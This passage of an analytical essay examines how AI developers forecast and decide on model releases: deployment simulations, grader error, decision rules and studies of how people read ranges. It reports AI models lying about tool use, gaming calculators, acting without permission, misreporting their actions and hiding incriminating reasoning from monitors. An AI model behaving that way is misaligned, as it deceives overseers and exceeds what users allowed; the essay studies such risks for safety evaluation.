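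The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would go up or down. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. When Williams and colleagues included the other kinds of misbehavior, it was right for 84% of changes that large. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got the direction right in 7 of the 13 cases, about what chance would produce. OpenAI says it uses these prompts for launch decisions. They are still useful for showing how a model handles difficult requests that a random sample would rarely contain.

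The simulation did not beat the simpler method of assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, although Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that it would. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of flags. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

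Two or three categories decided that result. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation did much better on lying about tools, where the rate had tripled, and worse by about as much on fabricated facts, where the rate had barely changed. Calculator hacking then made it worse overall. The simulation had the smaller proportional error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer deciding about a release cares most about large changes, which the assumption of no change always misses, but doesn't know before release which rates will change.

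The test was reasonably strict, though not a pure forecast. OpenAI registered its first predictions in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The first predictions did not significantly beat the assumption of no change either.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. Williams and colleagues showed this by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates. They estimate that with a perfect replay the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference, which they say they have since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users. Web searches and other tools are harder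 to replay because their results change from day to day.

Even a perfect replay would leave other errors. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The method also can't measure behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 replies, and a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

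### Errors that the comparison cannot detect

The same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, so the two can agree closely and still both differ from the true harm rate. Suppose OpenAI forecasts 20 flags per 100,000 replies and then observes exactly 20. If the grader catches between 50% and 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags up to 20 of every 100,000 harmless ones, the true harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40 per 100,000. It would be 0 if every flag were a false alarm, and 40 if every flag were correct but the grader missed half of the harmful replies.

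Williams and colleagues say they measured their rates with a fixed procedure that OpenAI has validated but that may be imperfect. They also warn that graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning. If later models write down less of what they are doing, graders will miss more deception, and the forecast and observed rates will both fall, so the forecast would look accurate while the actual harm rate went up.

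Outsiders can make rougher forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using OpenAI's recent data. An outside auditor could also use a different grader, and disagreements between the two graders would reveal errors that OpenAI's own comparison can't.

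### From a forecast to a decision

Williams and colleagues write that such forecasts can inform a decision to release a model, but they do not say how. For example, a company might have a forecast of 20 harmful replies per 100,000 and a release threshold T of 40. If it allows for a five-fold error in either direction, the range is 4 to 100. This allowance is realistic because 19 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of five of the observed rate. This example leaves out grader error for now.

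| Rule | What it compares with T | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 20 | release |
| Worst-case rule | top of the range, 100 | withhold |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | midpoint, 52 | withhold |
| Minimax regret, partial release | (40 − 4) / (100 − 4) | release to about 38% of users |
| Expected loss, all rates from 4 to 100 equally likely | mean, 52 | withhold |
| Expected loss, flat prior on a logarithmic scale | mean, about 30 | release |

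If the company can't release the model to only some of its users, minimax regret favors withholding it, even though the forecast is only half of T. An error of a factor of five adds 80 to the rate if the forecast is too low but subtracts only 16 if it is too high, so the midpoint of the range is 52 per 100,000 replies, which is above T, at 40. Releasing the model to some users can limit the largest regret to 22.5 per 100,000 replies, compared with 36 for withholding it and 60 for releasing it to everyone.

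How much the rules' results differ depends on how wrong the forecast could be. If it can't be wrong by more than a factor of two, the top of the range is 40 or less and every rule allows release. If the largest possible error is between a factor of two and about 3.7, the developer would withhold the model under the worst-case rule but release it under all-or-nothing minimax regret. Above 3.7, the developer would withhold it under both. If OpenAI's software repairs did reduce the largest error to a factor of 2.5, the range would be 8 to 50, and the share of users who get the model under minimax regret would rise from 38% to about 76%.

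A record of past forecasts also gives the company evidence for a prior, which it lacks in the running example. It can divide each of the 20 observed rates for GPT-5.4 by its forecast and treat the 20 ratios as equally likely to apply to the next forecast. On average, the observed rate was about 2.4 times the forecast. A forecast of 20 then implies a mean of about 49, so the company withholds the model. Without calculator hacking, the average ratio is about 1.5 and the mean is about 29, so the company releases it.

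The decision therefore depends on a single past mistake. Excluding that mistake is defensible if the repair fixed its cause, but a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to conclude that its worst error won't happen again. The company could test the repair by running the repaired simulation on GPT-5.4 and checking whether the forecast for calculator hacking is near 35.

The record also suggests that a symmetric range is too optimistic. All five GPT-5.4 forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low, as was every forbidden-content forecast for the two earlier releases that missed by that much. If the company assumes a forecast could be too low by up to a factor of five but too high by only up to a factor of 1.5, the range becomes 13 to 100, and the minimax-regret share falls from 38% to about 31%.

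The grader's errors widen the range further. If the flag rate could be anywhere from 4 to 100, and the grader's accuracy is as uncertain as in the earlier example, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 200. The minimax-regret share is then 20%. The record of past forecasts doesn't measure the grader's errors, so the company would need human labels to narrow the part of the range they cause.

### When a company cannot rule out a dangerous capability

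Developers' best-known release policies set limits based on what a model can do rather than how often it causes harm in use. A model that reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, needs stronger safeguards. If those safeguards work, the model can have a low harm rate even though it is well above the threshold. A model below every capability threshold can still lie to its users often.

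Koessler and colleagues explained in 2024 why companies preferred capability thresholds. Releasing a model might mean accepting, for instance, a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. Nobody could reliably distinguish that from a 0.02% increase, but a company can test whether a model answers questions about pathogens correctly. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base release decisions mainly on those thresholds. They also warned that a limit on estimated risk gives developers a reason to produce low estimates.

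Capability tests can be inconclusive too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards against theft of the model and against its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards, but it applied them because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

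OpenAI did much the same in 2026. In early August, it said it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* states that the model did meet the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

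Both companies applied something like the worst-case rule to the question of what the model could do. But the cautious option was to add safeguards rather than withhold the model, so caution required a much smaller sacrifice. If the safeguards prevent harm worth 50 times what they cost, adding them is better on average whenever the chance that the model needs them is above 2%. Minimax regret also favors adding them, because the regret from unnecessary safeguards is only their cost. The three decision rules agree over a wide range of beliefs, so a company can act sensibly without settling on a probability.

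The safeguards required more computing and delayed training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted one of these larger runs on August 28, after setting stricter requirements.

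A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold still has to determine whether its safeguards are good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work only days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were solid enough to make slowing down unnecessary. To settle such a disagreement, each company would have to estimate how much harm gets past its safeguards. This harm rate is uncertain for the same reasons that led companies to use capability thresholds.

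### GPT-6.1 Astra and comparisons with the previous model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, to report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

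This decision was about how the model tended to behave, so it is closer to a harm-rate decision than the August one. But neither report gives a rate, a limit or a range. Zeff reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas, which suggests that the previous model was at least part of the standard.

OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in making the case for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol. The overview covers many other tests but gives no rate at which OpenAI would have held the model back.

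Comparing a new model with the current one can show which causes more harm even when their ranges overlap, provided the grader is equally accurate on both. That assumption is doubtful for GPT-6 Astra. The same overview reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitor relied on that reasoning and the share of misbehavior it caught fell from 80% to 40%, the number of correct flags would halve with no change in behavior. OpenAI found the problem mainly in tests that told the model to avoid detection, and Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. So the improvement is probably real, but the number of flags alone doesn't show how large it is.

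Sampling error could matter too. If the grader flagged 20 of every 100,000 of Sol's tasks, then 54,000 tasks would produce about 11 flags for Sol and 5 for Astra, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 200 per 100,000, the counts would be about 108 and 54, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

Comparing a new model with the old one also doesn't show whether the old one was acceptable. A company that requires each model to be no worse than the last will keep a high harm rate if it starts with one. The rule can also be too strict, because a new model may be useful enough to make up for slightly more harm. According to Zeff, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. To show that withholding it was the right choice under the running example's loss, OpenAI would have to weigh that benefit against the extra deception.

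### Publishing a limit together with a rule

None of the documents described here gives both a numerical limit on the harm rate and a rule for deciding when the rate is known only as a range. The deployment simulation study publishes rates and the GPT-6 Astra overview describes improvements, but neither sets a limit. Some developers have published numerical limits. For example, xAI's 2025 risk framework limited how often its models could fail certain tests. But a model that fails 1 in 20 difficult test prompts does not necessarily cause harm in 1 in 20 real conversations, and developers using such a limit still need a rule for when the estimated range includes values both above and below it.

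The safety margin in the EU's code of practice comes closer to such a rule, but companies choose its size. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit that code and a California law on AI transparency. It still bases its management of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the capability thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a release report would need to state which definition it uses.

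Deployment simulation gives some idea of how large a margin would have to be. With T at 40, a company that wants to cover the typical error of 1.5 would release only if the forecast is below about 27. To cover a five-fold error it would have to be below 8, and to cover an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, below 2. The last of these would rule out most models, since 18 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were higher than that. (A single threshold for all 20 is unrealistic, because inventing a search is much less serious than helping with a violent crime.)

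A developer that didn't want such a large margin could use two limits, as British nuclear regulators do. The regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A developer could release a model to everyone if the whole range is below T, withhold it if the whole range is above T, and otherwise give it to the minimax-regret share of users while people check the flagged replies. The developer would have to publish T, the grader's accuracy intervals and the allowance for forecasting error before running the simulation. Outsiders could then check its decision after release, as they can already check OpenAI's forecasts against the rates it observed.

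## Arguments for reporting a range and for reporting a single estimate

The people who measure a model's harm rate often don't know which decision rule their readers will use. A reader who uses the worst-case rule or minimax regret needs the ends of the range, while one who uses Bayesian expected loss needs a mean. In the running example, the analysts could report a range of 112 to 668 harmful conversations per 100,000 or a single estimate such as 334.

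### The case against false precision

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) uses "incredible certitude" to describe exact figures that rest on assumptions nobody can support. One example comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws would cost. In March 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office wrote that the estimate was uncertain but did not quantify the uncertainty. The economist Alan Auerbach had earlier written that official estimates for tax changes could often be twice or half as large and still be honest. If the same was true of the health care bill, the saving could have been from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

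Manski's practical objection is that readers who take such a figure at face value see no reason to collect better data or hedge their decisions. If T is 450 and executives see only the estimate of 334, the model seems to pass comfortably. They would have little reason to pay to calibrate the judge better, or consider releasing the model to only some users.

Analysts can also mislead readers with an accurate number if it measures the wrong quantity. Manski criticizes researchers who cannot credibly estimate the quantity that matters and so estimate a different one. An AI company would do this if it reported the flagged rate in place of the harm rate. A million conversations can give a precise flagged rate, such as 500 ± 14 per 100,000, but that rate measures how often the judge flags conversations, not how often they are harmful.

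When Manski presented early work on ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman said, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski considers three defenses of reporting a single estimate, which are that the public cannot cope with uncertainty, that a single figure simplifies decisions, and that a shared figure helps groups coordinate. He finds little evidence for the first, because people differ greatly in how they handle uncertainty. The other two have some merit. If every developer used the same prior for its judge, regulators could rank models quickly. But the ranking could be wrong, because a judge can be much more accurate on one model's answers than on another's.

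### Who makes the value judgment

Another argument for ranges is that they leave the value judgment to the person accountable for it. Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand stronger evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

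Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician about to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet about to inoculate pet monkeys, so no single verdict suits both. If everyone had to meet the physician's standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to report the probability that the batch is safe and let the physician and the vet each decide.

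An analyst who declares a model "safe" has the same problem if readers have different thresholds. Suppose the company's threshold is 450 and that of a school that wants to use the model is 150. With flat priors on the judge's accuracy, the chance that the harm rate is above the threshold is 21% for the company and 96% for the school, so the analyst can inform both readers with one probability distribution. But the company's 21% depends on the prior, and would be 39% with a flat distribution over the range. An analyst who reports the range lets readers choose both the threshold and the prior.

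Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which also takes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis either, but admitted that the objection might be fatal to his proposal.

Rudner's argument also applies to ranges. The analyst in the running example has accepted that the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.60. How much evidence to demand before ruling out a lower value, such as 0.50, depends on how much harm would follow from being wrong. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they have to make value judgments for practical reasons. Rudner advised being precise about which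 value judgments one is making. For the analyst, that means publishing the limits on the judge's accuracy and explaining why they are not wider.

Economists usually don't leave the decision to their readers. Of the 471 empirical papers Opocher counted in the American Economic Association's journals from 2015 to 2025, 321 recommended a policy.

### What a range leaves out

The main argument for a single estimate is that some readers can't decide without one. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average result, needs nothing from the data except the probability distribution of the unknown quantity. For the release decision, the mean of that distribution is enough, but the range alone allows any mean from 112 to 668.

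Readers who get only a range will supply their own prior, and many will use the midpoint, which can be an odd choice. The midpoint of Manski and Molinari's range for the infection rate in Illinois was about 26%, near the top of Stoye's better-supported range, which ended at 27.9%.

The midpoint also changes a lot when an analyst allows for a more extreme value. Lowering the smallest possible sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.50 raises the midpoint by 67, but it raises the mean with flat priors on accuracy by only 30, from 339 to 369.

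The analyst usually knows more than the reader about where in the range the true rate is likely to be. They may have read hundreds of flagged conversations, and may know how colleagues chose the calibration examples and whether earlier judges got worse on newer models. A report that leaves this out makes the reader guess at something the analyst has evidence about, even if it looks neutral. That guess can change the decision, as the choice between the two flat priors did earlier at a threshold of 360.

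Readers have good reason to trust a single estimate if the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Simeone shows that a risk-neutral decision-maker who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than act as if it were correct. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. A forecaster who gave every new model the average record of past models could be perfectly calibrated without telling the company anything about the model it is considering releasing.

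Checking calibration also requires knowing how earlier forecasts turned out, and companies rarely learn a model's true harm rate. OpenAI, for instance, could check its forecasts only against later flags.

### Recommendations with a guarantee

An analyst can also recommend an action and give an upper bound, R, on its loss. Whatever the truth is, the bound must hold with probability at least 1 − a, where a is a small number such as 5%. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) works out what this guarantee is worth to a decision-maker who doesn't know the data well and has a safe default with a known loss, C. Losses range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible.

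Suppose the decision-maker follows the recommendation only when R is at most C. Then

expected loss ≤ C + a × (1 − C)

The proof has two cases. If the bound holds, a recommendation that the decision-maker follows loses at most R, so it is no worse than the default. The bound fails with probability at most a, and the recommendation can then lose up to 1 − C more than the default.

In the running example, the loss from releasing the model is its harm rate, and the loss from withholding it is the 450 units of lost benefits. Suppose the company's monitoring would shut the model down before it did more harm than a rate of 2,250 would cause. Dividing both losses by 2,250 puts them on the scale from 0 to 1, so C is 450/2,250, or 0.20. The top of the range, 668, gives an R of about 0.30. The company withholds the model because R is above C.

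If the judge had flagged 0.35% of conversations instead of 0.50%, the top of the range would be 417. R would then be about 0.19 and the company would release the model. When a is 5%, a company that follows this rule has an expected loss of at most 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.24. That is 540 units per 100,000 conversations, or 90 more than it would lose by always withholding.

The 5% could come from the calibration labels. Ignoring sampling error in the flags, the top of the range is too low only if the judge's sensitivity is below its lower limit or its specificity is above its upper limit. If the limits are set from the labels so that each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the top of the range is too low at most 5% of the time. This holds only if the judge is as accurate on the new model as on the calibration set.

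The guarantee also depends heavily on the cap of 2,250. Without monitoring, every conversation could in principle be harmful, and the expected loss could exceed that of withholding by almost 5,000 units, or 11 times the model's total benefit. For losses with no ceiling, Andrews and Chen use a different guarantee, that the loss divided by the bound averages at most 1. A decision-maker who follows a recommendation only when such a bound is at most C has an expected loss of at most 2C. In the example, that limit is 900 units, 450 more than the loss from withholding.

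Andrews and Chen also prove that an analyst can start from a confidence set, meaning a set of values that contains the truth with probability at least 1 − a, without getting a worse bound on the loss. Suppose any recommended action comes with a bound R on its loss that holds with probability at least 1 − a. Then the set of harm rates at which that action would lose R or less contains the true rate with at least that probability, so it is a confidence set. The action with the smallest worst-case loss over this set can't lose more than R at any rate in it, because the recommended action already meets that limit.

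This result supports reporting a range. An analyst who publishes a range and its confidence level doesn't need to know the reader's losses or threshold, because the reader can work out the recommendation and the bound.

The analyst and the reader also don't need to share the same goals, as long as the bound is credible. Andrews and Chen suggest that analysts could prove their bounds are credible by selling insurance. An evaluator might charge $50,000 for a policy that pays $1 million if the loss exceeds the bound, and let the company buy it before anyone sees the data. If the bound fails at most 5% of the time, the evaluator doesn't lose money on average. But to settle a claim, people would have to read tens of thousands of conversations to find the true harm rate. An evaluator could also avoid ever paying a claim by always setting R at 1, which is a valid but useless bound.

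### Which readers a range serves

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, asked which decision-makers should want a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability for each. They found that sets suit people who want the best result they can count on with a stated probability, such as 95% (known in finance as the value at risk). A decision-maker who has only the set should choose the action with the best worst case. If the analyst designed the set around the decision-maker's own gains and losses, that choice does as well as one made with all the probabilities. Calibrated probabilities suit people who care about the average result.

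The choice of set can change the release decision. Suppose an analyst uses flat priors on the judge's accuracy and wants a set with a 95% chance of containing the harm rate. The usual interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, and its top is about 583. But a low harm rate is no reason to withhold the model, so a better set leaves out only the highest 5% and ends at about 551. If T is 570, a company that wants to be 95% sure of not losing by releasing would withhold the model based on the first set but release it based on the second.

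This example needs a prior because a model's harm rate is a single unknown number, whereas Kiyani and colleagues study outcomes that vary from case to case, such as patients' diagnoses. Andrews and Chen's guarantee needs no prior, but the 95% is how often the method works, not the probability that this particular range is right.

A reader who cares about average losses also has to consider what could happen outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, calculate the highest average loss that is possible when the truth lies outside the set with probability at most a. If the worst loss outside is greater than the worst loss inside, it is

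worst loss inside + a × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

Suppose a company is 95% sure that the harm rate is between 0 and 417, T is 450, and monitoring again caps the harm at 2,250. Releasing the model gains at least 33 units if the rate is inside the range, but could lose up to 1,800 if it is outside. The highest average loss is −33 + 0.05 × 1,833, or about 59, so the company withholds the model even though the whole range is below T. If it were 99% sure, the highest average loss would be about −15, which is a gain, and it would release the model. A report that gives only the two ends of a range therefore omits the probability that the true rate lies outside it and the maximum harm if it does, both of which the company needs to make its decision.

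### Analysts whose employer wants to release

Manski's list of bad practices includes "conflating science and advocacy", which means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion decided in advance. An analyst at an AI company may feel pressure to do this before a launch.

With T at 360, an analyst who reports a single estimate can get the model released just by choosing flat priors on accuracy instead of a flat distribution on the range. Neither option rules out any value that the other allows, so a reviewer would find it hard to show that the choice was wrong.

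Narrowing a range dishonestly is easier to catch than choosing a convenient prior. An analyst who reports a range could bring all of it below 360 by claiming that the judge's specificity is at most 0.997, which would lower the top of the range to 335. But this claim implies that at least about 60% of the flags are false alarms, and a reviewer could test that by reading about a hundred flagged conversations.

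Widening a range can seem modest, but it can also help an analyst who wants a release. Under all-or-nothing minimax regret, the company would withhold the model at a threshold of 360 because the midpoint of the range, 390, is above it. If the analyst concedes that specificity could be as low as 0.995, the bottom of the range falls from 112 to zero and the midpoint falls to 334, so the company would release the model. A wide range would also help the company if a regulator could block a release only by proving that the harm rate was above the limit. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence about both ends of the range.

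One safeguard is what Opocher calls a normative pre-analysis plan, in which researchers choose their estimator and decision rule before they collect data. An AI developer could add its threshold, accuracy intervals and priors to the plan. Such a plan protects less than it would in a clinical trial, because developers test many versions of a model during training and may already know roughly how many flags the final version will get.

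Opocher also asks when it is worthwhile for a policymaker to demand a researcher's full data and redo the analysis. For a release decision, this could take fairly little effort, since a regulator would learn a lot from the calibration labels and a random sample of the flagged conversations.

### A combined report

Analysts can report both a range and a single estimate. Manski recommends showing first what follows from assumptions weak enough to be credible, and then what stronger assumptions add. For budget forecasts, he suggests publishing a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes. If the law requires a single number, the forecasting office could use a fixed convention to choose one within that interval.

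For the running example, with T at 450, a combined report could contain:

| Part of the report | Running example | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | sensitivity 0.60 to 0.90, specificity 0.996 to 0.999 | check them against human labels |
| Range | 112 to 668 | apply the worst-case rule or minimax regret |
| Chance that the true rate is above the range | at most 5%, if the calibration fits the new model | allow for harm outside the range |
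| Mean with flat priors on both accuracies | 339 | apply Bayesian expected loss |
| Mean with a flat distribution over the range | 390 | see how much the prior matters |
| Mean at which the decision flips | 450 | compare it with their own view |

Readers who reject all the analyst's priors can still use the last row of the report, because they only have to decide whether their own mean would be above or below 450. Few people have an opinion about the mean of a harm rate, so the analyst should translate this threshold into a share of flags that are false alarms. With a flat prior on sensitivity, the mean is 450 when about a third of the flags are false alarms. Someone who has read a sample of flags and thinks half were false alarms can then see that their view favors release.

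The combined report takes longer to read, and readers can quote it selectively. The company's press office could announce a harm rate of 339 while a critic warned of 668, both quoting it accurately. Manski calls such contradictory figures "dueling certitudes" when each side presents its own as fact. The analyst can reduce the problem by naming one headline estimate before seeing the flags and always printing it next to the range.

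The analyst's choice of which priors to name can also mislead. The flags are equally consistent with a prior whose mean is 500, but both means in the table are below 450, so a hurried reader might conclude that every reasonable person would release the model. Including at least one prior that leads to the opposite decision, with the reasons someone might hold it, would show that the decision depends on the choice of prior.

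Many release decisions don't need this much detail. If the whole range is below T, even after allowing for the chance that the true harm rate lies outside it, the analyst can say so in a sentence and put the priors in an appendix. The extra rows are most useful when T lies between the means, because readers who saw only one estimate would not know that a different prior would reverse the decision.

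## Experiments on how people decide from ranges and single numbers

Whether analysts should report a range or a single estimate depends partly on how readers use each, and psychologists have tested some of this. Most participants were students or members of the public, who read ranges for quantities such as temperatures or unemployment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed many of the experiments in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019).

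### Which values readers think are likely

A reader who sees only the two ends of a range has to guess which values between them are likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people make that guess. According to EFSA, participants could answer that every value was equally likely, that the middle values were more likely, or that the extremes were. Without other clues, most chose one of the first two answers, in roughly equal numbers, and between 8% and 12% chose the extremes, depending on the risk described.

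In the running example, any symmetric distribution has a mean of 390, so a reader who uses Bayesian expected loss would release the model at a threshold of 450. But the chance that the harm rate is above 450 is 39% with a flat distribution, about 34% with a bell curve that has 95% of its weight inside the range, and 50% if the rate is equally likely to be at either end and nowhere else.

Assuming that the true harm rate is more likely to lie toward one end of the range can reverse the decision. In two studies, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017, *Seeing What You Want to See*) found that people's motives and worldviews affected how they read a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes this pattern for a range of predicted global warming. People who accepted climate change more readily tended to see a bell curve or to think the higher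 values more likely, while those who accepted it less tended to see a flat distribution or to think the lower values more likely.

Something similar could happen inside an AI company. Suppose a member of the launch team thinks the probability falls steadily from the bottom of the range to zero at the top, and a member of the safety team thinks it rises steadily from zero at the bottom. Their means are about 297 and 483, so at a threshold of 450 the first would release the model and the second would withhold it. Being good with numbers might not help, since the effect in the 2017 studies remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and reasoning ability.

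The effect shrank when Dieckmann and colleagues made the correct interpretation clear, for example with a graph. An AI company can't copy this remedy directly, because any curve drawn inside the range has to come from the analyst's prior. A curve would leave less room for wishful reading, but readers would adopt that prior, perhaps without noticing.

Adding a best estimate has a similar effect. In the 2015 studies, it led more people to see a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If an analyst prints 339 next to the range, many readers will probably conclude that rates near 339 are the most likely. That conclusion is reasonable if human labels support the estimate, but not if the analyst chose the prior for convenience.

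Technical training does not make it easy to predict which distribution a reader will assume within a range. In the 2015 studies, more numerate people were more likely to assume a bell curve. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more likely to assume a nearly flat distribution. An analyst who wants engineers to use a particular distribution should therefore show it to them.

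Some people look mainly at the ends of a range. EFSA describes a survey by Johnson and Slovic in which 22% of people focused on the highest value, and another study in which 20% chose an extreme value. Focusing on the highest value isn't necessarily a misreading, because anyone using the worst-case rule should do so. The survey answers don't show whether someone believes the highest value or is only being cautious.

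Reporting only one end of the range could mislead more people. When forecasters gave the chance of a climate event as "over 30%", most readers assumed that it was close to 30%, although it could have been anything up to 100%. A company could truthfully say that its harm rate is "above 112" or "below 668", and readers might form very different impressions depending on which it chose.

### Decisions scored against a known best choice

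Weather researchers have tested whether people decide better when a forecast includes its uncertainty. Many use a road-salting game from *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, supervised by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, describes a version with 304 students. The analysis included 284 of them.

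Each student managed a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights, the student could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore the better choice when the chance of freezing was above one in six (about 17%). Every student saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days in 100, and others saw correct advice on whether to salt. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost so luck did not affect the results.

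These are the results for the 150 students who started with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts:

| Shown with the temperature | Average loss per night compared with the best choice | Salted needlessly (chance of 10% to 16%) | Failed to salt (chance of 17% to 23%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Days in 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% |

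Showing the percentage reduced the average loss by about a third, or roughly 0.76 standard deviations, which is a large effect for this kind of experiment. But for the other 134 students, who started with forecasts whose errors were twice as large, the type of information made no significant difference. They also trusted the forecasts less, even after the forecasts improved. A developer whose first published forecasts are badly wrong might have the same trouble getting people to use later ones.

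The percentage did not help with close decisions where salting was the better choice. When the chance of freezing was just above the 17% threshold, students who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% of those who saw only the temperature. Of the 155 students who saw a percentage or a number of days, only 2 reported comparing it with the ratio of the salting cost to the penalty, which sets the threshold. Those who gave a cutoff put it at about 31% or 27 days in 100 on average. A release committee is less likely to make this mistake if the report prints T next to the harm rate.

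Correct advice did not significantly improve decisions either. Just above the threshold, students ignored it about half the time. LeClerc suggests that students may have distrusted the advice because nobody had explained the rule behind it. The advice also lacked the bound on losses that Andrews and Chen's method requires. A committee that receives only a recommendation to release might also ignore it.

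Other weather experiments tested ranges. In Roulston and colleagues' original study, people made better decisions when they saw how likely the temperature was to fall within the usual forecast error of the single forecast. EFSA also describes an experiment by Savelli and Joslyn. People who saw a temperature range with a stated probability were more likely to issue a weather warning than people who saw one temperature. The researchers thought the range helped participants tell likely events from unlikely ones.

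These experiments support giving a committee the probability that the harm rate is above T when the analyst can defend a prior. They don't show whether the committee should get a range when the analyst can't. LeClerc calls the uncertainty in these experiments first-order, meaning that an event may or may not happen but its probability is given. A range of harm rates expresses second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probability itself.

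The students also learned the actual temperature after each decision. A release committee seldom gets such feedback, so it has much less chance to improve with practice.

### Whether a range reduces trust

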